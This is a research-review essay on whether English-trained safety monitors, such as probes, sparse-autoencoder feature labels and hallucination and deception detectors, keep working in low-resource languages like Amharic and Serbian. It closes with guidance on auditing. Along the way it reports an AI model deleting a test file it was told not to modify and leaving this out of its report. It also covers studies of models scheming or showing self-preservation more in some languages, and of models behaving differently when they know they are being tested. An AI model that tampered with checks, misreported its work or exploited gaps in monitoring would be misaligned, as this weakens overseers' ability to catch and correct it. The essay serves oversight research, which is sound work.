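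The two studies are therefore less contradictory than their titles suggest. Aziz and colleagues show that some signal about harm survives in low-resource languages, and Balani and Panda show that an English probe can't use it to distinguish similar requests. We can't tell from either result how well the model itself separates such requests in Amharic. To find out, researchers would have to train a probe on hard negatives in Amharic and compare it with the English one.

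### Hallucination detectors trained in each language

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) compares hallucination detection across languages. Hallucinations are false answers that a model presents as fact. The researchers asked four models from the Llama and Mistral families questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They then trained small classifiers on activations from the final layer to predict whether each answer was correct.

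In questions about capitals, the models' average accuracy fell from 77% in English to 26% in Urdu. Detection held up much better if the classifier trained on the language it would monitor. These are the average AUROC values for detectors that read the outputs of the attention mechanism, the part of a model that combines information from different tokens:

| Detector's training data | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
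|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same language | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| English only | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| All five languages | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The English-trained detector scored 0.80 in English but did little better than guessing in Urdu, although the Urdu activations contained enough information for an AUROC of 0.70. When an English-trained detector fails in another language, that is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the relevant information in that language.

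Datta and colleagues explain this with an example in which English false answers score around −5 and correct ones around 5, while Urdu false answers score around 10 and correct ones around −10. Either language is easy to classify by itself, but the English classifier gets nearly every Urdu answer wrong. Moving the threshold wouldn't help, because the order is reversed. In the actual results, the order was closer to random than reversed, which suggests that the English direction was largely unrelated to the Urdu one.

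The German score also fell by 0.12, so poor transfer wasn't limited to low-resource languages. This may be partly due to using the final layer, which prepares words in the output language. A detector that uses the middle layers might transfer better.

In *MultiHaluDet*, Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) report a steeper decline in performance as language resources decrease. Their detector combines information from many layers, and they tested it on question-and-answer data translated into three languages. With activations from Mistral 7B, AUROC on one dataset was 0.98 in English, 0.96 in French, 0.89 in Bengali and 0.79 in Amharic. It is unclear from their description whether they also trained the detector on the translated examples, so the decline could reflect poor transfer, weaker information in Amharic or both. Datta and colleagues tested no language with as little text as Amharic, so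 their finding that detectors still work in other languages may not extend to it.

Alvi and colleagues' second dataset has a problem similar to easy negatives. Its correct answers are reference answers, while a small language model wrote the false ones, so a detector could do well by recognising the difference in style. AUROC was slightly lower on this dataset than on the first, at 0.76 in Amharic with Mistral.

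### Deception probes and easy transfer

The strongest transfer results are for detecting deception. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on English examples in which Qwen2.5 1.5B gave either a true answer about a capital city or a deliberate lie. The probe separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.000. The lie prompts were longer, but the result was the same after Nyoma padded the honest prompts to equal length.

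All four are high-resource languages, in which the harm probes also did well. The prompts for lies told the model to give false answers as part of a fiction game, whereas the honest prompts asked directly, so the probe could have recognised the game in each language instead of the deception. In a separate test within each of three model families, Nyoma trained probes on one way of eliciting lies and tested them on another, with an average AUROC of 0.873. This suggests that something beyond the wording transfers, but also that the perfect scores may depend partly on the shared template. Nyoma didn't repeat the test with different templates across languages.

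### Four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts and rewrote them to fit local culture, so translation errors are less of a concern than in Balani and Panda's work.

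For each language they subtracted the average activation of safe prompts from that of harmful ones. If $r_{\text{en}}$ is this difference in English and $r_\ell$ the difference in language $\ell$, the share of the English signal that the language retains is

$$R_\ell=\frac{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

At layer 16, this share was below 10% for every combination of language and model except Swahili in Llama, where it was about 27%. Some values were negative, including −7.4% for literal translations into Amharic in Llama, where harmful prompts scored lower on the English direction than safe ones.

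Suppose a monitor has an AUROC of 0.99 in English and its scores are equally spread out in both languages. Its AUROC in the low-resource language would be about 0.74 if it retained 27% of the signal, and about 0.59 if it retained 10%.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the other harm studies. In Qwen2.5, Swahili retained −1.1% of the English signal for literal translations, which would put AUROC slightly below 0.5. Balani and Panda's probe reached 0.786 for Swahili in a Qwen2.5 model, even with hard negatives. The studies used different prompts, layers and methods of building the direction. A plain difference of averages can depend heavily on a few dimensions with very large values, while Balani and Panda rescaled every dimension before fitting their probe. A low retained share may therefore be partly due to how it was measured.

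Oppong and colleagues also applied English-trained logistic probes to the four languages. The probes often gave harmful prompts in Hausa and Twi a low probability of being unsafe, although the results varied between layers. In Mistral, the probes rated Swahili prompts as fairly likely to be unsafe even though the Swahili and English directions pointed slightly apart. A high probability alone isn't evidence of transfer, because a probe may also rate harmless Swahili prompts as likely to be unsafe.

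The literal and culturally adapted prompts gave almost the same direction within each language, with cosines between 0.95 and 0.996. Oppong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models represent the harmful concepts but don't connect them to refusal. The similarity is weak evidence for this, because they subtracted the same average of safe prompts from both sets. Anything that distinguishes the safe prompts from the harmful ones, such as topic or length, would make the two directions similar. They acknowledge that tokenization may also distort the measurements, especially in Amharic.

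### Whether a larger model would help

No study appears to have tested an English-trained harm probe in low-resource languages across several sizes of one model family. Aziz and colleagues, Balani and Panda, and Oppong and colleagues each compare models of roughly equal size. Nyoma studied Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B but tested transfer between languages only in the 1.5B model.

The closest comparison comes from the hallucination detectors. Datta and colleagues tested two sizes each of Llama and Mistral, and published the English scores along with the percentage change in every other language. The table converts these to AUROC for detectors trained only on English. It averages five sets of questions, or three for Urdu:

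| Language | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Mistral 7B | Mistral 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| German | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Bengali | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Urdu | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

The larger model does better in every language, but most of the gains are small and English improves too. The gap between English and Bengali hardly changes from Llama 8B to 70B (0.19 to 0.18), though in Mistral it narrows from 0.24 to 0.18. Even in the larger models, a detector trained on English still performs close to chance in Urdu.

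The models in each pair also come from different releases (Llama 3.1 and 3.3, for example), so differences in training may account for some of the improvement. The task also changes with the model, because each detector has to recognise that model's own mistakes, and a stronger model makes fewer and perhaps subtler ones. The task stays the same for harm probes, because whether a prompt is harmful doesn't depend on the model.

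## Do feature labels hold in languages they were not written from?

In Gemma 3, SAE features labelled for a topic miss Serbian sentences more often than English or Russian ones, and the labels don't indicate this. The problem is smaller in larger models, with most of the improvement coming between 1 and 12 billion parameters. It matters to auditors who search the labels for a term such as "deception" and watch the matching features. They use this method because training a probe requires examples of the behaviour it should detect.

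### How a feature gets its label

An SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to inspect. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) automated this work in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they showed a second language model 40 short passages with the active words marked and asked for a description. This costs about $200 per million features.

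To score the descriptions, they gave a model each description with a mix of passages and had it predict which passages would activate the feature. These passages came from the same text sample, so a good score shows little about languages that are rare in that sample. Serbian makes up about 0.25% of web pages, so 40 random web passages would include Serbian only about one time in ten.

The choice of passages also affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the passages with the strongest activations produces specific labels that miss part of what the feature responds to. A wider selection captures more of it but can make the label too vague to be useful.

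Auditors already use features. In April 2026, Anthropic examined a transcript in which Claude Mythos Preview deleted a test file after being told not to modify test files. A feature related to knowingly breaking rules became active as the model deleted the file, although the model didn't mention the deletion in its final report.

### One language in two scripts

Karne tested whether labels hold across languages, using Serbian as a control. People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one script to the other without losing information. If a feature responds to a sentence in only one script, neither grammar nor translation quality can explain the difference.

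The test used 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts in FLORES+, an updated version of FLORES-200. Claude Opus 4.6 reworded the English sentences and translated the new versions into Serbian and Russian. Native speakers then checked the results and corrected 29% of the Serbian paraphrases, usually changing a few words.

In Gemma 3 27B, versions of the same sentence shared many active features. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.73 between the two Serbian scripts and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian in Cyrillic. Changing the script altered the features less than rewording an English sentence did, which gave an overlap of 0.63. Overlap between English sentences and Russian paraphrases averaged 0.39 and peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, compared with an average of 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern with lower overlaps.

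### Features that miss Serbian

Karne then looked at individual features. He selected those that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and kept the ones whose labels described content and not spelling, grammar or language. If such a feature was silent on another version of the same sentence, he counted a miss. The table gives the miss rates for labels written by Claude Sonnet, at the four layers where labels were available:

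| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian text 30.1% of the time on average, about four times as often as an English paraphrase. They missed Serbian in Cyrillic script 1.35 times as often as in Latin script (95% interval 1.23 to 1.48), although at layer 16 the miss rates for the two scripts hardly differed. The ratio was almost the same with labels from Google's Gemini, and the features missed Cyrillic more often in every topic group.

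Most of these features still worked in Serbian. At layer 53, they were active on about 65% of the matching Cyrillic sentences but only about 4% of unrelated ones. An auditor would therefore catch many sentences about a concept by watching several of its features, provided the features don't all miss the same sentences.

Karne suggests that the miss rates follow the amount of training text. English accounts for 40–45% of web pages, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for under 0.3%, and Serbian web users favour the Latin script. But ranking the languages and scripts by tokens per word gives the same order, with 1.24 for English, 1.88 for Russian, 1.98 for Latin Serbian and 2.26 for Cyrillic Serbian. Differences in token count explained only 3% of the variation in feature overlap between the scripts. Karne didn't report the same check for the miss rates, so tokenization could still contribute to them.

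### Not every miss is a missed concept

Some misses don't show that a feature overlooked the concept in its label, because the concept wasn't in the sentence. Karne inspected 60 misses by hand and judged that 92% of the labels fitted the feature's strongest examples at least partly, but the labelled concept was present, even partly, in only 58% of the missed sentences. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness" responded to a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands in every version except Cyrillic Serbian. That label failed in English too, because it didn't describe everything that activated the feature.

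In other cases the text clearly contained the concept. For example, a feature labelled "diseases and conditions" did not activate on the Latin-script Serbian version of a sentence about infectious diseases. These misses matter more to an auditor because harmful content could pass unnoticed. The check is too small and relies too much on one person's judgement to show how common they are in each language.

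The feature selection also inflates the gap between English and Serbian. Every feature had already responded to the English original, so it was likely to respond to a paraphrase of it. Karne accepts that the differences between languages are therefore upper bounds. The comparison between the two scripts is more reliable because the selection used one language in each script.

Karne read features only at the last token, so a feature that responded to the Serbian word for "airport" mid-sentence but not at the last token would count as a miss. An auditor who scanned every token might catch it but would also get more false alarms.

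The labels could hold less well in other languages than in Serbian. Serbian is closely related to Russian, one of the two languages used for selection, and it would not count as low-resource under Aziz and colleagues' cutoff of 0.1% of web text. Amharic, for example, is not closely related to Russian and falls below that cutoff.

### The gap at 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters

Karne repeated the label test on Gemma 3 1B and 12B with Gemini's labels. The SAEs come from Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, chose the four layers at the same relative depths in every model. The table compares miss rates for English paraphrases with the average for the two Serbian scripts, using Gemini's labels at all three sizes:

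| Depth | 1B, English | 1B, Serbian | 12B, English | 12B, Serbian | 27B, English | 27B, Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.0% | 13.8% | 15.5% | 23.2% | 13.6% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 15.2% | 35.6% | 11.7% | 20.4% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| 65% | 7.1% | 36.8% | 8.5% | 26.0% | 8.3% | 22.3% |
| 85% | 5.9% | 53.8% | 10.0% | 32.6% | 7.9% | 26.3% |

Serbian has the higher miss rate in every model and at every depth. At 85% depth, the gap shrinks from 48 points in the 1B model to 23 in the 12B and 18 in the 27B. In log-odds, it falls from 2.9 to 1.5 and then 1.4, so there is little sign of further narrowing between the two larger models. At 25% depth, the gap is 5 to 8 points at every size, with no trend.

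The gap between Serbian's two scripts doesn't shrink in the same way. At 85% depth, the miss rate is 8 to 9 points higher for Cyrillic than for Latin in all three models. The ratio of the Cyrillic miss rate to the Latin one rises from 1.18 in the 1B model to 1.33 and 1.36 in the larger ones, but only because both rates are lower there. Larger models seem to handle Serbian better without performing more equally across the two scripts.

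Part of the improvement could come from the SAEs. The 1B model's SAE has the most features per dimension, so it may split more concepts by language, which would raise the miss rate. In the 27B model, a dictionary 16 times larger lowered the feature overlap, but Karne didn't repeat the label test with it. The models may also have learned from different amounts of Serbian text.

### Toxicity features in 13 languages

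*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team, avoids labels and selects features by how they behave on toxic text. For each feature $f$, the researchers computed

$$\Delta_f=P(f\text{ active}\mid\text{toxic})-P(f\text{ active}\mid\text{clean})$$

and kept the features with the highest values. Their classifier flags a text if any of these features is active at any token. They tested it in Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, with about 5,000 examples in each of 13 languages, including Amharic and Tatar. In English, it reached an F-score above 0.90 in both models.

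The researchers then compared the ten features most related to toxicity across each pair of languages. Similar languages, especially European ones, had the highest overlap, and distant languages had much less. The overlap was strongest in the middle layers, and somewhat stronger and more stable in the 8B model than in the 1.7B.

Features selected in English worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and especially poorly in Amharic. Transfer was better overall in the 8B model. This is more direct evidence that scale helps than Karne's comparison, because both SAEs have 16 features per model dimension. However, two model sizes can't show whether the gap between English and Amharic would keep narrowing, or whether Amharic gained as much as the other languages.

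These results are also somewhat optimistic. The reported scores are from the best layer for each language, chosen using the test results. An auditor without labelled Amharic text couldn't make that choice. Half of the test examples were toxic, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F-score of 0.67. The test also had no hard negatives, on which English-trained harm probes did badly.

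### Where safety features are shared

In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) looked for features that predict whether a model will give a harmful answer. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B in eight languages, all with more text than Amharic. For each language and layer, they selected the five features most informative about harmful answers and the five most informative about harmless ones.

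In all three models, these features predicted best in the late layers. Languages shared the most safety features in the middle layers of Llama and Gemma, but in the late layers of Qwen. An auditor of Llama or Gemma therefore faces a trade-off between the layers where the features predict best and those where they transfer best across languages.

English shared the fewest features with the other languages. In the late layers, its average Jaccard overlap with any other language was at most 0.033 in Llama, 0.042 in Gemma and 0.125 in Qwen. Two sets of five features with one in common score 0.11, so in Llama and Gemma English usually shared none. This is a bad sign for auditors who start from English features, though comparing more than five features might reveal more sharing. English was also the only language whose questions weren't machine translations, which may have lowered its overlap.

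Some safety features carry information about language as well as harm. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar turned off five harm-related features in Hindi, the share of harmful answers fell from 27% to 8% in Llama and from 51% to 20% in Qwen, but both models also answered in Hindi less often. In Gemma, where the harm and language features pointed in more distinct directions, the answers stayed in Hindi, but the share of harmful ones fell only from 11% to 8%. An auditor can compare these directions before turning any features off, using only the SAE's weights.

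### Why a silent feature is ambiguous

If a "violence" feature doesn't activate on an Amharic text, the text may contain no violence, or the model may have failed to represent its meaning. The model may also represent the violence in a way the feature doesn't capture. For example, the activation could fall just below the feature's threshold, or a different feature could represent the concept.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, show how the last of these happens. In Gemma 2 2B, they found a feature that was active on most words starting with S but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" was active instead, and it had absorbed the more general "starts with S" concept. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from this second feature, it no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

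Absorption follows from how SAEs learn. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of the activation $x$ and penalises the number of active features $\lVert f\rVert_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_0$$

Suppose an SAE has one feature for violence and another for the Amharic word for murder. Activating both adds $2\lambda$ to the training loss. If the Amharic feature's direction already includes violence, that feature can reconstruct the activation alone and add only $\lambda$, so training favours leaving the general feature inactive. Chanin and colleagues found this effect, called absorption, in every SAE they tested, but their tests covered first letters, not translations. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the SAEs that Karne used were trained with a method that reduces absorption. Karne still acknowledges that a more general feature may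 activate in place of a specific one.

The SAE may also lack a feature for the concept. In the transcript with the deleted test file, a different tool, which turns activations into text, suggested that the model's activations represented a grader at about 10% of tokens. Anthropic found no SAE feature for this and suspected that its SAEs were too small to have learned one.

A probe trained on activations from text in the language can help separate these explanations. If it detects violence in Amharic texts where the feature doesn't activate, the model represents the violence and the feature misses it. If the probe fails too, the information may be absent from the activations, or the probe may have had too few training examples.

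Active features also need checking, because a feature can be active in two languages without having the same effect in both. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Buntine (2026) found more than 20 features in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 that were often active at the start of translation, whatever the languages. Across 23 language settings, only one of these features in each model consistently improved translations when amplified and worsened them when removed.

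### What multilingual labelling could repair

Karne proposes drawing the example passages for each label from several languages, or flagging features that respond inconsistently to translations. He hasn't tested either idea. With a quota of passages per language, the model that writes the label would at least have examples of how the feature behaves outside English. A directory could also publish miss rates by language beside each label, so an auditor would know not to rely on a feature in Serbian, for example.

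*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* reports spending about $5 on writing labels for 540 features and $45 on scoring them. Repeating the scoring in ten languages would cost about $450, which is still cheap for a small set of safety features. A harder problem is that the scoring model must be proficient in each language, and it may not be in Guarani or Jinghpaw.

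With better labels, an auditor would know where a feature fails, but the feature still wouldn't respond there. To cover those gaps, the auditor could select new features using examples in the target language, as the Qwen team did. With a tenth of the original data, or about 400 examples per language, the team's classifier kept 99% of its performance on average across 13 languages. The auditor could then monitor the English and Amharic features together. If the SAE has no suitable Amharic feature, it would need retraining on more Amharic text.

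## What should an auditor assume about a language the audit has not tested?

An auditor should assume that an English-trained monitor gives no assurance in a language where no one has tested it, even if a larger model has a higher average alignment score. Alignment can vary widely among low-resource languages in the same model, and alignment of general meaning may not extend to the concept the monitor should detect. A threshold set in English may also be wrong in another language.

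### Nine African languages in Gemma 4 31B

In *Geometric Representations of African Languages*, Said and Shock (2026) tested how well probes transfer from English in a recent and fairly large model, Google's Gemma 4 31B. They trained a probe to tell whether an English sentence was about a city, a language, a food or a landmark, then applied it unchanged to translations into nine African languages and, for comparison, Danish, Finnish and Quechua. The sentences combined 44 names with 37 templates, and the test names did not appear in the probe's training data. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

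The last column shows SVCCA, a measure of general similarity to English. It finds directions in each language along which translations vary together, then averages the strongest correlations and subtracts the score for shuffled pairs.

| Language | Accuracy, layer 4 | Accuracy, layer 19 | Accuracy, layer 59 (last) | SVCCA, layer 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 54% | 71% | 32% | 0.69 |
| Swahili | 48% | 61% | 28% | 0.69 |
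| Finnish | 34% | 55% | 26% | 0.68 |
| Amharic | 50% | 54% | 29% | 0.69 |
| Quechua | 37% | 51% | 26% | 0.62 |
| Somali | 35% | 49% | 27% | 0.68 |
| Hausa | 41% | 44% | 29% | 0.69 |
| Zulu | 33% | 40% | 27% | 0.68 |
| Wolof | 31% | 38% | 26% | 0.66 |
| Songhai | 36% | 38% | 27% | 0.64 |
| Igbo | 32% | 33% | 26% | 0.68 |
| Yoruba | 29% | 26% | 27% | 0.68 |

At layer 19, the probe averages 43% across the nine African languages, but it reaches 61% in Swahili and is at chance in Yoruba. At the last layer, it does little better than chance in any language.

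SVCCA barely predicts this. Yoruba's score is nearly the same as Danish's, and across the twelve languages the correlation between SVCCA and accuracy is only 0.22. This may be because the strongest correlations SVCCA finds reflect the sentence templates, which every language shares, and not the names. Similarity after a rotation predicts accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.68, but it ranks Quechua last, although the probe does better in Quechua than in seven of the nine African languages.

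Bad translations may explain some of these failures, because Gemini 3 Pro translated the sentences and no one checked them independently. The study also tested the type of thing a sentence is about, which is a much simpler concept than harm. It had no smaller Gemma 4 model for comparison, so it can't show whether scale helped.

The languages rank differently here than in the harm-probe studies. Amharic is among the better-performing African languages here, but it had the worst results when Balani and Panda tested harm probes in two smaller models. A good result for one concept in one model is therefore weak evidence about another concept or model.

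### An English threshold that only English passes

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) shows how badly a threshold can transfer between languages. The paper studies a direction that separates a model's ordinary assistant behaviour from role-play. Earlier researchers had used English activations to set a lower limit along this direction, below which a system should intervene.

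Yoo and colleagues computed the average position of ordinary answers in 31 languages in Qwen3 32B. Only English was above the limit, and the other languages tended to be further below it the less web text they had (rank correlation 0.83). In Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, position also depended on the amount of web text, so models of this size still have the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol translated the prompts without human checks, which may account for some of the differences.

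A monitor with this limit would raise false alarms in every language except English. In the work of Aziz and colleagues, lower scores instead meant that harmful prompts in low-resource languages could fall below the alarm threshold. An auditor can't predict which kind of error an untested language will produce without knowing what a low score means for that monitor.

### Is behaviour worse in these languages?

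Weak monitoring matters more if models also behave worse in the affected languages. *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (Truong, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested for scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. The study used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model holds conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour and another scores the transcripts from 1 to 10.

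Researchers tested Qwen3-30B-A3B in six languages and averaged its scores for five behaviours, including deception and self-preservation. The average was 2.07 for English and Chinese, which they believe make up most of the training text. It was 2.77, or 34.2% higher, for Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Vietnamese.

This is a small effect from little data. About half of the 0.7-point difference comes from self-preservation, which scored 1.0 in English, Chinese and Arabic but 4.4 in Vietnamese. Without that category, the second group would score only 18% higher. Truong and colleagues report a p-value of 0.039, but their test shuffles 30 averages as if they were independent. There are only 15 ways to pick two languages out of six, so a test that shuffled whole languages couldn't give a p-value below 0.067.

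The researchers acknowledge that translation may also explain part of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated the instructions for the conversations, and language instructors checked ten samples, in Chinese and Spanish only. None of the six languages is low-resource under the usual definitions. The researchers also scored transcripts and didn't examine activations. The study gives auditors a reason to test other languages, but not an estimate of how much more scheming to expect in Amharic.

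### What to test in each language

Native speakers should write the test prompts or check the translations. In Karne's study, native speakers corrected about seven times as many Serbian paraphrases as English ones. Checkers who know only a related language may miss problems. For *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), researchers used their knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi to check prompts in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. They acknowledge that this can't guarantee that a prompt is equally harmful in the target language and culture.

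The harmless prompts should include hard negatives, because easy ones made English-trained harm probes look much better than they were. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AFRIGUARD*, describe a useful way to construct them. For each local scenario, they had the language model Grok 3 write safe and unsafe prompts in English, then machine-translated the prompts into ten African languages. Native speakers corrected the translations, and three labelled each prompt as safe or unsafe. In one Swahili scenario about fake charities for refugees in Goma, the safe prompt is a question about how to register a charity there, and the unsafe one is a request for a phishing email that impersonates the UN refugee agency.

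This method controls for topic but not for wording, because the unsafe prompts often state their purpose openly. A harder test would add harmless phrases native to the language that sound dangerous, because translated English idioms may lose their double meaning.

The auditor should then set the threshold using harmless prompts in that language, test it on separate examples and report each language's results individually. If people write the language in two scripts, the auditor should test both.

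### How many examples are enough?

Suppose a monitor misses a share $m$ of harmful prompts. The chance that it catches all of $n$ independent examples is

$$(1-m)^n$$

If the miss rate is 5%, the probability of finding no misses is 0.051 with 58 harmful prompts and 0.048 with 59. An auditor who tests 59 harmful prompts and finds no misses can therefore rule out a miss rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence.

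The same calculation works for the threshold. If the auditor sets it at the highest score among 59 harmless prompts, they can be 95% confident that it will flag fewer than 5% of similar prompts. A minimal test thus needs 118 prompts per language, or 11,800 for a model that supports 100 languages. The prompts are cheap to run, but the auditor also has to find native speakers to check them, which is expensive.

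A test that allows no misses will reject many good monitors. The table shows how many misses an auditor can accept and still rule out a 5% miss rate, and how often a monitor that really misses 2% would pass:

| Harmful examples | Misses allowed | Chance that a monitor with a 2% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% |
| 124 | 2 | 55% |
| 500 | 16 | 97% |

Collecting about 500 harmful examples is realistic for some languages. Azime and colleagues' test set has roughly 1,000 prompts in each of its ten languages, about half of them unsafe.

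Pooling languages leaves too few examples to test each one. If 59 examples cover ten languages, each has about six, and six detections in a row rule out only miss rates above 39%. Testing many languages also makes it more likely that a bad monitor will pass in one of them by luck. If the true miss rate is 5% in each of 20 languages, the monitor has a 63% chance of passing the 59-example test in at least one. Keeping that chance below 5% requires 117 examples per language.

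The examples must also be independent of each other and resemble the harm that the monitor will need to detect. An auditor who tested fifty-nine rewordings of one request about explosives would learn little about how well the monitor detects fraud.

### Can a tested language stand in for an untested one?

Aziz and colleagues trained a classifier on high-resource languages plus one of six low-resource languages, then tested it on the other five. In Gemma 2 9B, the average F-score was 0.908 on the low-resource languages left out of training and 0.912 on the one included. In Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 0.792 and 0.843.

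In Llama 3.1 8B, the score fell from 0.804 to 0.628, which is lower than a classifier would score by labelling every prompt harmful. Borrowing can work, but an auditor needs test examples in the new language to find out whether it has worked. The harmless prompts in these tests were also easy.

### Translating the input into English

Another option is to translate each message into English and run the monitor on the translation. This may be adequate for deciding whether a request is harmful, because the answer doesn't depend on how the model processes it. But an audit for deception has to examine how the model processed the original message, and the translation produces different activations.

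The model may also behave differently in the two languages, as the refusal rates reported by Aziz and colleagues suggest. Azime and colleagues compared answers to the same prompts in English and in African languages. GPT-5.6 Sol scored how well each model handled the risk, from 0 to 100:

| Model | African languages | English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 43.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46.3 | 82.2 | 35.9 |
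| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 19.0 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | 50.6 | 70.0 | 19.4 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 2.1 |

The gap is much narrower in the larger Gemma model, but slightly wider in the larger AfriqueQwen model, which developers adapted to African languages. For every model except GPT-5.6 Luna, an audit in English would make behaviour in the original language look much better than it is.

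### Counting refusals

Models may refuse harmful requests more often when they detect that they are being tested, so an auditor who counts refusals and ignores activations may overestimate how often a model refuses in normal use. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, told four models of 24 to 72 billion parameters that a conversation was a safety test. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 14.4 percentage points across five Indic languages and by 10.6 points in English.

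Automatic scoring can also be less reliable in some languages. Garg and colleagues asked native speakers to check the judge model's labels. Chance-corrected agreement, where 1 is perfect, was at least 0.85 in four of the languages but only 0.56 in Telugu.

A model may also give a harmless answer because it didn't understand the question. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers 64.3% of the time in English and 52.7% in four lower-resource languages. The lower rate may reflect poor comprehension, since the models identified the goal of the request in 99.2% of English cases but only 10.0–48.4% of cases in the other languages. An auditor should therefore count real refusals separately from unusable answers. Otherwise, a larger model that understands Amharic better could appear less safe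 than a smaller one.

### A small classifier trained on the languages

A separate classifier that reads only the text avoids having to transfer a probe from English. Azime and colleagues trained one with 270 million parameters on their African-language data and additional English data. They describe it as competitive with models up to 30 times larger, and compare it with ShieldGemma 9B, Google's model for detecting unsafe content.

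ShieldGemma is a weak baseline. Its average F-score in the ten African languages was 53.1%, when random labels would score about 50%, and its 27B version did worse. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B scored 90.6% on the same task. For detecting harmful requests, training on the target languages seems to matter more than model size.

The small classifier may not perform as well on prompts from real users. Grok 3 wrote both the training and test prompts, so the classifier could have learned some patterns specific to Grok 3's writing. The classifier also can't replace an audit of activations, because it can recognise a request for a phishing email but not a hidden goal in the model that answers it. It is most useful as an additional safeguard in languages where the internal monitor is untested or has failed.

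### What to report about the other languages

For each tested language and script, an audit report should give the number of harmful and harmless examples, the misses and false alarms, and who checked the prompts. It should also identify the model version and the layer that the monitor reads, because the miss rate measured on one model may not hold for its successor.

The report should then name the languages that the model supports but the auditor didn't test, and describe any other safeguards that cover them. An average over the tested languages can't replace this list. The report can simply say, "We tested this monitor in English, French and Swahili. We don't know its miss rate or false-alarm rate in Yoruba, and a lack of alerts in Yoruba is not evidence that the model is behaving safely."
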